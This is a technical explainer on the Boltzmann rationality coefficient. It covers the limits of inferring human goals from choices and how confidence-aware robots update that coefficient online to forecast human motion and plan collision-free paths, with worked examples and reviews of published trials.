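Few studies have hundreds of choices from each person. Pooling everybody's choices to fit a single β works if people are alike, but if they aren't, the pooled value may describe none of them. For example, if one person has a β of 5, another chooses at random, and both make the same large number of trips, together they take B 66% of the time, and A and C 17% each. The pooled estimate is 0.37, which predicts 52% for B, 36% for A and 12% for C. No single β fits their combined choices, even though each person follows the rule exactly.

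Separate estimates avoid this problem, but they are noisy, and they are infinite for anyone with a perfect record. Hierarchical models compromise by treating each person's β as a draw from a population distribution. They estimate that distribution from everyone's data, which gives a prior with some evidence behind it. Suppose β averages 1 in the population with a standard deviation of 0.5. Weighting the population mean and the person's own estimate of 0.55 by their precision gives about 0.68. With more trips from the same person, the population mean would get less weight.

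Even a precisely estimated β may not apply to another task. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* describes a preregistered comparison of inverse temperatures across several computer tasks. The strongest correlation between any two of them was only 0.23 in magnitude, in a sample of about 550 people. Noise in the individual estimates weakens such a correlation. A joint model that allowed for this noise gave 0.35, which still leaves nearly 90% of the variation in one task's inverse temperature unexplained by the other's.

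β can also shift within an experiment. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, the experimenters varied how noisy people's wins and losses were, and the fitted inverse temperature was lower when either was noisier. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* offers a more general explanation, which is that the same parameter can capture different mental processes in different tasks.

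These results came from learning tasks on a screen, and walking may be more uniform. Still, they are a reason not to measure someone's β in an empty corridor and rely on it in a crowded station.

### Consistency and stakes

So far the utilities have been fixed at 4, 5 and 1. Recorded choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the utilities, so doubling all three utilities would halve the estimate of β to 0.28, and recording more trips could not show which version was right. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

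Measuring utility in metres fixes its scale in a simple model of walking, but the scale is harder to fix when utility combines several things. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) worked with a robot arm that had to learn how much a person cared about it moving efficiently, staying close to a table and avoiding a laptop. Each concern had a weight, and the researchers required the squared weights to sum to one. Without this constraint, they could not have compared values of β across different sets of weights.

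When the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, β depends on the units used for each concern. Suppose a person's choices imply that β times the weight is 3 for distance and 4 for closeness to obstacles. The squares of 3 and 4 add up to 25, so β is 5 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If we now record closeness in units half as large, its values double, so β times its weight falls to 2. β is then about 3.6 and the weights are about 0.83 and 0.55, although the person has made the same choices for the same reasons.

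Virk and colleagues also fix the overall size of the reward weights. Their method first estimates the ratio of the weights to the temperature, then uses the assumed size to separate the two. If the assumption is right and the play is informative enough, the errors in the weights and the temperature shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves them. A wrong assumption causes errors that more data doesn't correct. For example, if the method assumes a size of 1 when the true size is 5, it estimates a temperature of 0.4 when the true temperature is 2. It still estimates the relative weights correctly, which is enough for many predictions.

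Sequential choices create a further ambiguity. Suppose a model adds a bonus for arriving at a street corner and subtracts the same amount for leaving. If the person doesn't discount the future and every walk that reaches the corner also leaves it, the total reward of every route stays the same. With discounting, the bonus and the deduction can still be set to cancel. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to such adjustments, each of which assigns an arbitrary number to every state.

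### Goals and ways of deciding

Fitting the coefficient assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer without that assumption. They describe a person with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, haste, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

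Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour places no restriction on the reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. More observations would not help, because the result already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

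Very different explanations can fit the same choices among the routes home. Someone who takes B 72% of the time, A 27% and C 1% might value A, B and C at 4, 5 and 1 and have a β of 1. They might instead value them at −4, −5 and −1 and have a β of −1, in which case they usually pick the route they like least. Or they might be indifferent to all three and follow a habit with those frequencies. We exclude the second explanation only by requiring β to be at least zero, and the third only because the Boltzmann rule doesn't model habits.

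Scientists often deal with problems like this by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Any such program must be almost as long as the shortest description of the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour. So an explanation that adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour is close to the shortest possible. They give three:

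- The person wants nothing and has a planner that always produces this behaviour.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

None of these would help a robot assist someone. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of the bias would have to include such details. They present this part as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the theorem. Program length also depends on the programming language, and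 someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short.

Their argument about opposite goals doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the true reward function and have the true planner reverse it back before using it, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by at most a few symbols in any reasonable language. So even with a perfect record of someone's life, we could not use Occam's razor to determine whether they want something or its opposite.

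Leaving the utilities free limits what a good fit can show, because the Boltzmann rule can then match any set of positive probabilities over one list of options by setting each utility to the logarithm of its probability. The person who took A six times and B four times fit poorly when we assumed B was worth more. With free utilities, the fit assigns A the higher utility instead. Whether we interpret the choices as unusual tastes or a regular mistake therefore depends on what we assume about the utilities.

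### What extra assumptions can recover

One solution is to give people a known goal and fit β to how well they pursue it, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The utilities are then on a known scale, and the calculation for the three routes applies. But this works only if people adopt the goal, and if the fitted β also holds when they pursue their own goals. The weak correlations between tasks make the second condition doubtful.

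Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way of pursuing it. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Requiring β to be positive is a small assumption of this kind, and adopting the Boltzmann rule is a much larger one.

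Other data can help too, but it also needs interpretation. Watching people in several environments can narrow down the reward function if we already know how they plan, but it doesn't separate goals from planners. We can also ask people what they want, but their answers are behaviour too, and using them requires assuming that people know their goals and report them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

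Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the Boltzmann assumption, a learner with unlimited data still ranks all possible courses of action correctly when it uses the wrong value of β, because the error only rescales the reward. If the person's β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, it infers that the three routes are worth 2, 2.5 and 0.5 (up to a constant), which preserves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps. If the learner only needs to know the best course of action, the person only has to give every action some chance and be most likely to take the best one. A learner that assumes perfect choice does not have this tolerance for error.

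This helps anyone who has to guess β, but the full ranking is guaranteed to stay correct only if nothing but β is wrong. The learner also has to know how actions lead to outcomes and how much the person discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022.

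The street corner example shows why. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. A bonus of 9 for reaching the corner and a charge of 10 for leaving it on the next step then cancel exactly, so the person's behaviour cannot rule them out. If a robot plans with a discount factor of 0.89, the charge counts for only 8.9, and the corner appears to be worth 0.1. The behaviour fits a bonus of 9,000 and a charge of 10,000 equally well, and with those values the corner appears to the robot to be worth 100. This is a worst case, and a learner that favours modest rewards might never infer values this large.

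Small errors in the measured probabilities can also mislead, especially when β is low. At β = 0.01, the rule gives routes A, B and C probabilities of 33.6%, 33.9% and 32.6%. Changing the sign of all three utilities reverses the person's preferences, but the probabilities only move to 33.1%, 32.8% and 34.1%. Telling the two cases apart would take a few thousand trips. Skalse and Abate proved that the same weakness affects every model in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour.

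The result about a wrong β also requires the person's true β to be the same everywhere. Suppose someone has a β of 1 at one junction, where the better turning is worth two units more, and a β of 3 at another, where it is worth one unit more. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers gaps of two and three units, and wrongly concludes that the second junction matters more to the person. Confidence-aware prediction assumes that β can change in this way during a walk, so a single value fitted to a whole record isn't enough.

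## Updating the coefficient in real time as a measure of model confidence

A robot crossing a room with someone needs a current measure of how well its model explains that person's movement, rather than an average over the whole walk. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as a hidden quantity that can change from one step to the next. Their robot re-estimates β after every movement it observes, and its forecast widens as β falls and narrows as β rises.

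Updating the coefficient this way assumes that the model's recent accuracy is a guide to its future accuracy, as *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) states. This is reasonable when the cause of the prediction errors lasts for several steps, as a spill on the floor does. But the update gives no warning of the first unexpected step, because until then the person has done what the model predicted.

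### One step at a time

The robot cannot observe β, so it keeps a belief, which here means a probability for each value on a short list. When the person takes an action a, the robot updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(a | β) × b(β) / Σ P(a | β′) × b(β′)

P(a | β) is the probability the Boltzmann rule gives to the action at that value of β. The sum runs over every value β′ on the list, so the new probabilities add to one. A value gains probability if it gave the action a higher probability than the values on the list did on average.

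β can be any number from zero upwards, but limiting it to a short list of values keeps the update fast. Fisac and colleagues use about ten values on a logarithmic scale, so each is a fixed multiple of the one before (about 1.8 if, for example, ten values run from 0.05 to 10). This spacing suits the rule because going from 0.1 to 1 changes the predicted behaviour a great deal, while going from 9 to 10 hardly changes it. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, found five values enough for a significant improvement over a fixed β. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) also suggests five, but in that paper a large β means low confidence, the reverse of the usual convention.

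Suppose a person can step towards a known goal, sideways or away from it, with utilities of 0, −1 and −2. The robot considers three values of β and starts with a probability of one third for each.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a step towards the goal | 37% | 67% | 99.3% |
| Probability of a sideways step | 33% | 24% | 0.7% |
| Probability of a step away | 30% | 9% | 0.005% |
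| Belief after one step towards the goal | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Belief after a sideways step follows | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

The last row comes from multiplying each belief in the row above by the probability of a sideways step at that β. The products are about 0.060, 0.080 and 0.003, and dividing each by their sum, 0.144, gives the new beliefs. The middle value, β = 1, is now the most likely, because one sideways step is fairly ordinary for someone with that β. If the second step had been away from the goal, β = 0.1 would be the most likely, at 65%.

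One sideways step almost eliminates β = 5, and it takes eight more steps towards the goal to restore its probability to what it was before. This is because a step towards the goal is only 1.5 times as likely at β = 5 as at β = 1, while a sideways step is about 37 times less likely. The asymmetry arises because no probability can exceed one. At β = 1 the rule already gives the expected step a probability of 67%, so a higher β can't raise it much, but it can make a mistake arbitrarily improbable. This is convenient for a robot near people, since it becomes cautious faster than it relaxes.

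### Letting old evidence fade

Bayes' rule on its own treats β as a constant that the robot is gradually learning, so after a long stretch of predictable walking the estimate responds slowly to a change in behaviour. Twenty steps towards the goal would raise the probability of β = 5 to 99.97%. A sideways step would then reduce it only to 98.8%, and a second one to 69%. It would fall below 10% only after the third.

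Fisac and colleagues avoid this with a smoothing step between observations, which moves the belief slightly towards equal probabilities. Bajcsy's thesis gives the formula:

b(β) before the next action = (1 − ε) × b(β) after the last action + ε × b₀(β)

Here b₀ is the robot's initial belief about β. The formula amounts to assuming that at each step, β is redrawn from b₀ with probability ε. This makes β the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, a standard model in which something unobserved changes at random and affects what the observer sees.

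With ε at 0.1, the probability of β = 5 never rises above about 91%, however many steps the person takes towards the goal, and a single sideways step then cuts it to 12%. The probability also recovers faster after one step towards the goal and one sideways, as in the table, rising back above one half after five more steps towards the goal instead of eight. When the robot loses sight of the person, its belief drifts back to the starting distribution.

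A larger ε therefore makes the belief change faster in both directions, but stops the robot from ever being very sure. (One passage in Bajcsy's thesis has a small ε making the adaptation faster, which looks like a slip, since the formula implies the opposite.)

The same update works without the Boltzmann rule. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply it to a neural network that predicts how a human driver will steer and accelerate. The network outputs a normal distribution whose variance is divided by β, which is at most 1, so a β of 0.25 doubles the standard deviation. The belief covers only two values of β, one low and one high. It starts at 0.5 for each and is updated with the smoothing formula above. The forecast uses the average of the two values, weighted by the belief. This is a good argument for reading β as model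 confidence, because the network contains no utilities for the driver to maximise, so its β can hardly measure the driver's rationality.

### Confidence and destination together

So far the robot has known where the person is going. If there are several possible destinations, it can keep a joint belief, with a probability for every pair of a β and a destination g:

new b(β, g) ∝ P(a | β, g) × b(β, g)

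Suppose a door is straight ahead of the person and a window is to the left. For someone going to the door, steps forwards, left and back have utilities 0, −1 and −2, as before. For someone going to the window, a step left has utility 0 and the other two have −1. The person takes one step forwards and then five to the left. Without smoothing, a robot that knows only about the door ends with a probability of 72% for β = 0.1. If the robot also considers the window, and starts with all six pairs of goal and β equally likely, it ends with 91% for the window and only 14% for β = 0.1. Including the window lets the robot explain the steps to the left as movement towards a goal, rather than as almost random behaviour.

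If the person now turns round and keeps walking back, neither destination explains the movement well, so the probability shifts to low values of β for both. Fisac and colleagues tested a case like this by having people walk to two listed destinations and then back to the start, which was not on the list. The destination can also change during a walk, so the smoothing step may need to cover the destination too. Otherwise, someone who reaches the first destination and sets off for the second can look irrational for a while, because the old destination still has nearly all the probability.

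Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) present a recent version of the joint update in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. In their running example, the destinations are the locations of items in a grocery shop, and β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. They store log probabilities because the product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to represent. The model still needs a low β no matter how many destinations it includes, because a person may stop in the aisle to check a phone.

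*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) covers a person and a robot who control the same machine. Before the task, the software computes a set of ways the person might behave. During the task, it estimates a probability for each one, giving less weight to older observations. These probabilities always add up to one, so a candidate can have the highest probability merely because the others fit even worse. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify behaviour outside the set. In confidence-aware prediction, a β near zero works roughly like a "none of the above" entry, because it gives every action a reasonable probability.

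The joint belief takes more computation to maintain as the number of unknowns grows. Ten values of β and twenty destinations make 200 pairs, and a quantity such as walking speed can take any value in a range. Fisac and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation, in which the robot keeps a single running estimate of the other parameters and updates β as usual, as if that estimate were correct. Their quadcopter estimates walking speed this way, by averaging recent measurements.

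Using a running estimate saves computation, but any error in that estimate lowers the inferred β. In the example with the window, a robot whose running estimate was still "door" would assign β = 0.1 the same 72% probability as the robot whose model did not include the window. The robot will tend to be overconfident, however, if it picks whichever destination best fits the latest steps and then uses the same steps to judge how well the model fits. To save computation, Fisac and colleagues suggest re-estimating the other parameters mainly when confidence drops.

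### How quickly the robot can notice

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the shortest time in which a confidence-aware predictor could detect that its model is wrong. They assumed that the person moves in whatever way exposes the error soonest. In their simulated bookshop, the model expects the person to walk to the door at 0.6 metres per second. β could be 0 or 1, and the predictor received a new observation about every 0.45 seconds. The error counted as detected once the predictor assigned a probability of at least 90% to β = 0.

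With equal starting probabilities, this took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where the person started. In the open space near the door, the person can walk away from the door. In a cramped corner, any move that avoids the furniture is also one that someone heading for the door might make, so the robot has to wait for better evidence. In the slowest case, the person walks about 1.6 metres before the robot notices. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend that robots be more cautious in confined areas. These times are best cases, since real people have no reason to make their intentions so clear.

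They also found that detection takes longer when the robot starts out optimistic. In the three-step example, suppose only 0.1 and 1 are on the list and there is no smoothing. Two steps away from the goal raise the probability of β = 0.1 above 90% if both values start out equally likely, but it takes four if the robot starts 90% sure of β = 1. The kind of deviation matters even more, since with equal starting probabilities it takes eight sideways steps to reach the same level.

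An equal prior also builds in an assumption about confidence, because its effect depends on how the designer spaced the list. With ten logarithmically spaced values from 0.05 to 10, half the starting probability lies below 0.71. If the values were evenly spaced over the same range, half would lie above 5, and the robot would begin far more confident. The highest value in the list determines how sharply confidence can fall after a surprise, and the lowest determines how wide the forecast can become.

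The length of a step also affects the update, though less obviously. Suppose the steps in the example are a metre long, and the robot instead observes each metre as ten steps of ten centimetres, with utility differences a tenth as large. A metre walked sideways then reduces the odds of β = 5 against β = 1 by a factor of only 2.2 instead of 37, and a metre walked towards the goal multiplies them by about 25 instead of 1.5. For the same path, the robot's confidence now rises quickly and falls slowly, which is the wrong way round for safety.

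This happens because the update treats every step as a separate random choice. Someone who walks a metre in a straight line has probably made one decision rather than ten good ones in a row. Bajcsy lists the assumption of independent choices among the method's limitations and notes that a running estimate of β can compensate for it only by making forecasts too cautious. The example suggests that forecasts can also end up not cautious enough. A designer who changes the rate of observation should therefore at least recheck the list of values and ε, since an ε of 0.1 per step erases far more evidence per metre when the steps are short.

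### Three reasons for one sideways step

Three people walking to the door might each take the same step to the left for different reasons. The first has drifted off course while reading a phone, the second is avoiding a spill that the robot hasn't detected, and the third is going to a coat stand that isn't on the robot's list of possible goals. The update uses only the action and its modelled utility, so the robot reaches the same belief about β in all three cases.

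The person avoiding the spill will probably be back on course within a couple of seconds, while the one going to the coat stand will keep walking left, and the person with the phone might do anything. The robot could usefully respond to the spill by adding an obstacle to its map, and to the coat stand by adding a destination to its list. A longer record may help the robot tell the three cases apart, but only if it has some model of spills or unlisted destinations to compare with the record, and β alone doesn't provide one.

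Bajcsy objects to the term "rationality coefficient" because it implies that the person has made a mistake, and thinks the model is usually wrong when someone's behaviour doesn't match its predictions. This is plausible for a model that includes only distances and a few destinations, but the walking trials don't establish it. Fisac and colleagues set up the spill and the unlisted destination themselves, so the trials can't show how often a low β in an ordinary building comes from a gap in the map and how often from a distracted person.

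Other designs attribute unexpected behaviour to something other than a change in β. *Probabilistic And Optimal Human Navigational Intent Prediction* (Taherahmadi, 2022) keeps a belief over the person's destination, β and farsightedness (how much weight the person gives to later rewards), but allows only the destination to change over time. When someone turns halfway across a room, this model infers a new destination, whereas if a model has a fixed destination and a changing β, its predictions become less confident. Either explanation could be right, and a robot that allows both to change has very little evidence for weighing them.

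### High confidence in a wrong model

A high β is ambiguous too, because the belief measures how well the model has predicted the steps so far, and a wrong model can predict them well. Suppose the robot's model assumes that a person is going to the door, but they are going to a coat stand right beside it. Their path is nearly the same as the path to the door, so the robot's confidence grows with every step until the last metre or two.

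Bobu and colleagues saw the same problem when people guided a robot arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, a concern that was missing from the robot's model. Some demonstrations also happened to keep the cup away from a laptop, which the model did include, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. For demonstrations that passed close to the laptop, β was correctly low. The reverse error occurred when people had to keep the cup near the table, which was in the model. Most lowered it gradually, while the model's optimum was to push it down at once, so single demonstrations looked noisy, although together they indicated the right concern.

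The choice of utilities can completely hide a failure of the model. The quadcopter's formula gives standing still the same score as a step towards the door. If the list of actions includes standing still, the robot will become more confident that a person is walking efficiently to the door when they stop to read a message.

### Knowing only that the forecast is unreliable

A low β can have several causes, but a robot trying to avoid a collision arguably doesn't need to know which one applies. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun et al., 2021) presents a safety monitor for a robot car that meets a human driver. The monitor keeps a joint belief over β and whether the driver is leading or giving way. While one of these roles explains the driver's behaviour well, the monitor ignores manoeuvres that are very unlikely under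 the model. If β is low for both roles, it returns to guarding against nearly anything the driver's car could physically do, whether the driver is distracted, lost or avoiding a pothole.

This seems right for the next second or two, but if the robot never learns about the coat stand, its predictions will fail in the same way, and it will be just as slow, every time someone walks there. The reply also works only if the fallback is wide enough. Tian and colleagues' monitor falls back on physical limits, but under the Boltzmann rule a low β describes a person who picks a new direction almost at random at every step, whereas someone going to an unlisted destination walks steadily in one direction. In the three-step example, β = 0.1 gives a probability of only 0.25% to five steps in a row away from the goal, although a person who has turned back to fetch a coat would naturally walk that way.

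## From the updated belief to motion forecasts and safe robot plans

A belief about β makes a robot safer only if it changes where the robot goes, so the software uses the belief to forecast where the person may be at each future moment, then looks for a route that avoids the likely places. Both steps involve approximations, some of which leave the robot less cautious than a low β warrants.

### A map for each future moment

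The quadcopter's software divides the floor into small cells and computes a probability for every cell at every future time step. The result is an occupancy forecast, a series of maps with one map per time step. At the start, the person is in a known cell with probability one. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each action from that cell, and each action leads to a new cell. After the first step the person could be in any of several cells, so the software repeats the calculation from each of them and adds up the probability that arrives in every new cell x′:

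P(x′ next | β) = Σ P(x now | β) × P(a | x, β)

The sum runs over every combination of a cell x and an action a that leads to x′. The software makes one series of maps for each value of β and averages them, giving each the weight it has in the current belief:

P(x′) = Σ b(β) × P(x′ | β)

If the destination is also uncertain, the average runs over pairs of β and destination.

In the earlier example, a person can step towards a goal, sideways or away from it, and β can be 0.1, 1 or 5. After one step towards the goal, the robot gives these values of β probabilities of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. It then gives ten more steps straight towards the goal a probability of 46%. Almost all of this comes from β = 5, under which ten such steps have a probability of 93%. If the person next steps sideways, the belief in β = 5 falls to 0.02 and the probability of ten straight steps falls to 3%, so the forecast spreads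 over more of the floor.

The averaging has to come last. If the software averaged the action probabilities first, a step towards the goal would have a probability of 77%, and ten in a row would have a probability of only 8%, not 46%. Averaging first treats β as drawn afresh at every step, whereas averaging whole maps treats the person as either predictable or unpredictable throughout.

In Bajcsy's thesis, the update allows β to change between steps but the forecast keeps it fixed, so the two are not quite consistent. If there is a 10% chance of a change at each step, β stays the same for ten steps only 35% of the time. A forecast made when confidence is high is therefore probably too narrow in its later steps.

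### Checking a plan against the map

A planned route is a list of positions and times. For each entry, the software needs the probability that the person will be close enough for the robot to hit. In the quadcopter study, the robot must stay outside a square 30 centimetres wide centred on the person, however high it flies.

The robot won't follow its plan exactly. To save time, the planner treats the quadcopter as a point that can change velocity instantly, but a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate, and wind may push it. Fisac and colleagues handle this with FaSTrack, a framework that calculates in advance the furthest the robot can stray from the plan, assuming a limit on disturbances such as wind. It also supplies the controller that keeps the robot within this margin. For the quadcopter, the margin is a box around the planned position.

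The software adds the width of the box to the width of the square. If the box were 20 centimetres wide in each direction, a person anywhere in a half-metre square around the planned position could collide with the robot. The software adds up the forecast probability inside this larger square and rejects the position if the total exceeds 1%. The designer chooses this threshold, and a lower one makes the robot safer but leaves it fewer routes.

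This checks each moment separately, but a passenger or bystander would care about the risk over the whole flight. Suppose the collision probability is 1% at each of 20 moments. The risk over the whole flight is 1% if the same 1% of possible walks causes the collision every time, but 20% if a different 1% causes it at each moment. To tell these cases apart, the software would have to track entire walks, and there are far too many to do this in real time.

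Treating the moments as independent gives 18%, but Bajcsy rejects this as much too pessimistic. People and robots move continuously, so if there is no collision now, there probably won't be one a fraction of a second later. Dividing the same flight into 200 moments, with a 1% chance of collision at each, would raise the result to 87%, although nothing about the flight had changed.

Fisac and colleagues use the highest collision probability at any single moment as their estimate for the whole flight. Apart from the allowance for tracking error, the true risk under the forecast is at least this high and can be much higher. The estimate suits the search for a route because once a position fails the check, the planner can discard every route that passes through it.

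They acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic but argue that replanning makes up for it, because the robot can change course when a later forecast shows more danger. This works if the robot still has time to get out of the way. But their quadcopter flies at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction, and the person walks at about one metre per second, so a late correction may achieve little. The margin for tracking error makes the estimate more pessimistic, since the robot will rarely be at the edge of its box. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel, so even if the model of the person is right, the 1% is best read as a setting that controls caution, not as the probability that a flight ends in a collision.

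### The 2018 trials

Fisac and colleagues tested the whole system on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, who each walked once in each of three settings. A motion-capture system recorded their positions about 235 times a second. The researchers replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to its goal, and recorded the flight time and the smallest horizontal distance between robot and person. They compared a robot that updated β during the flight with two that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

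In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal included in the robot's model. All three robots performed about equally well, although the researchers had expected the robot with β = 0.05 to be slower. The adaptive robot started with low confidence in its model, but its confidence rose quickly, so adapting barely hurt its performance.

The second setting added the coffee spill that the robot hadn't detected. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance from the person and reached its goal sooner than either fixed robot. Both fixed robots came closer to the person. The one with β = 10 kept predicting that the person would return to the straight line and held its course. The one with β = 0.05 made large, sudden detours.

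In the third setting, the person walked to two listed goals and back to the unlisted starting point. The three robots kept similar distances from the person, but the adaptive one finished several seconds before the other two.

These results are encouraging for a method that adds only one number to the model, but they are limited. The two fixed values of β were close to the extremes, and no robot used an intermediate value such as 1. The trials therefore show that adapting β works better than being very sure or very unsure throughout, but they don't test whether it works better than a moderate fixed value. There were only 16 walks in each setting, and the people in the recordings could not react to the robot. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter, a small Crazyflie 2.0, around a person, but as a demonstration without the same comparison.

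The robot with β = 0.05 unexpectedly came closer to people than the adaptive robot did. Such a low β means very low confidence in the model, so this robot should have been the most cautious of the three. The likely explanation is how a low β affects predictions over several steps, which also matters for later versions of the method.

### Thousands of simulated walkers

The occupancy forecast takes a lot of computation because the software goes through every cell, action, destination and value of β at every step. In a simulation of ten people and five robots on part of the Berkeley campus, Bajcsy used cells 25 centimetres wide and forecast two seconds ahead. Each person's forecast took about 0.15 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a slow robot with one or two people nearby, but not for a fast robot in a crowd.

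Lu and colleagues replaced the sums with random samples. Their software creates 8,192 imaginary copies of the person, called particles, all starting from the person's current position. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Each particle draws one pair of β and destination from the current belief and keeps it for the whole forecast.
2. At each step, the particle draws an action from the Boltzmann rule for its own β and destination, and moves accordingly.
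3. The software blurs the particles' positions slightly, so that gaps between them don't appear as empty floor, and counts how much falls in each cell.

The share of particles in a cell approximates the probability that the person will be there. Because β and the destination stay fixed for each particle, counting particles has the same effect as averaging whole maps. The sampling error is small. If a region's true probability is 1%, about 82 particles will end up there, and the estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points.

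No particle depends on any other, so a graphics processor can move all of them at once. The researchers timed forecasts for one person with five values of β, ten destinations and 96 possible actions:

| Hardware and program | 2 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, plain Python | 0.130 s | 2.493 s |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.050 s | 0.229 s |
| Graphics processor, not compiled | 2.826 s | 3.253 s |
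| Graphics processor, compiled | 0.007 s | 0.008 s |

At 0.008 seconds per forecast, the software can make 125 forecasts a second. This is about 300 times as fast as the plain Python version, the comparison that Lu and colleagues emphasise. Compiling the program (translating it into efficient machine code) accounts for a factor of 11 on the ordinary processor. The graphics processor contributes a further factor of about 29, but without compilation it was the slowest option. The advantage also depends on the length of the forecast, and at two steps it was only 18-fold.

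The trials took place in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, where a wheeled robot patrolled a series of points while people walked between randomly assigned destinations that the robot did not know. A fixed camera tracked the people, and each forecast covered three seconds in half-second steps. In one experiment, with up to five people and 21 possible destinations, the software updated all the forecasts 11 times a second and planned a complete route ten times a second. The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. In another, with two people and eight destinations, the software made 45 forecasts a second and adjusted the robot's path 30 times a second, and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second. The 2018 quadcopter was limited to less than a quarter of that speed in any one direction.

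With several people in the room, the robot was at first too cautious because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movements for anyone the camera detected standing still. They also reset the belief to equal probabilities whenever someone left a destination. Ruling out fast movements makes sense for a shopper reading a label, but it also means the forecast excludes a sudden fast departure, at least until the camera detects that the person has moved.

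Two further choices make this robot less cautious than the quadcopter. It adds a large penalty to positions where the collision probability is 10% or more, whereas the quadcopter rejects everything above 1%. And where the forecasts for two people overlap, it keeps only the larger probability. If two people move independently and each has a 6% chance of being in a cell, the chance that at least one of them is there is nearly 12%. The combined map shows 6%, so the robot would apply no penalty even though the actual chance is above its 10% threshold.

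There were some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed. Some forecasts also passed through obstacles. They did not test a comparison robot with a fixed β, and they report speeds and forecast rates but not distances from people. The experiments show convincingly that confidence-aware forecasts can be computed quickly enough for a faster robot and several people, but not whether adapting β still makes that robot safer.

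### Confidence in a learned predictor

The forecasts described so far rely on hand-written utilities, usually the distance to a goal. Predictors for road traffic are more often neural networks trained on recordings. These networks can account for lanes, junctions and other cars, but they may fail in situations that were rare in the recordings.

Nakamura and Bansal use a driving network called Trajectron++ and divide its variance by β. To turn its predictions into a forecast, they keep only a central range of steering and acceleration values, then compute every position the other car could pass through in the next three seconds using values in that range. Together, these positions form a forward reachable tube. When β falls, the range widens and the tube grows.

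Computing such a tube while driving normally takes too long, so a second network, trained in advance, represents the tubes for a family of ranges and starting speeds. A collision check then takes about 0.004 seconds.

They tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. In both, the robot car approaches a junction at 21 metres per second and can avoid a collision only by braking. In the first, a driver waiting in the rightmost lane makes a U-turn, although Trajectron++ predicts that the waiting car will stay still or move slowly. With the confidence estimate, the robot car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and brakes at 4.2 metres per second squared to stop there. Without the estimate, it detects the danger only 10 metres before the line. Stopping from this speed takes 22 metres even at the maximum braking of 10 metres per second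 squared, so the robot car enters the junction and hits the other car.

In the second scene, a driver moves past a stop sign too early while the cars around it stay put. Trajectron++ predicts that this car will wait too, because its neighbours are waiting. The robot car begins to brake 48 metres before the line with the confidence estimate and 6 metres before it without. As in the first scene, it avoids a crash only when it uses the estimate. In both scenes, the estimate gives the robot car two more seconds of warning.

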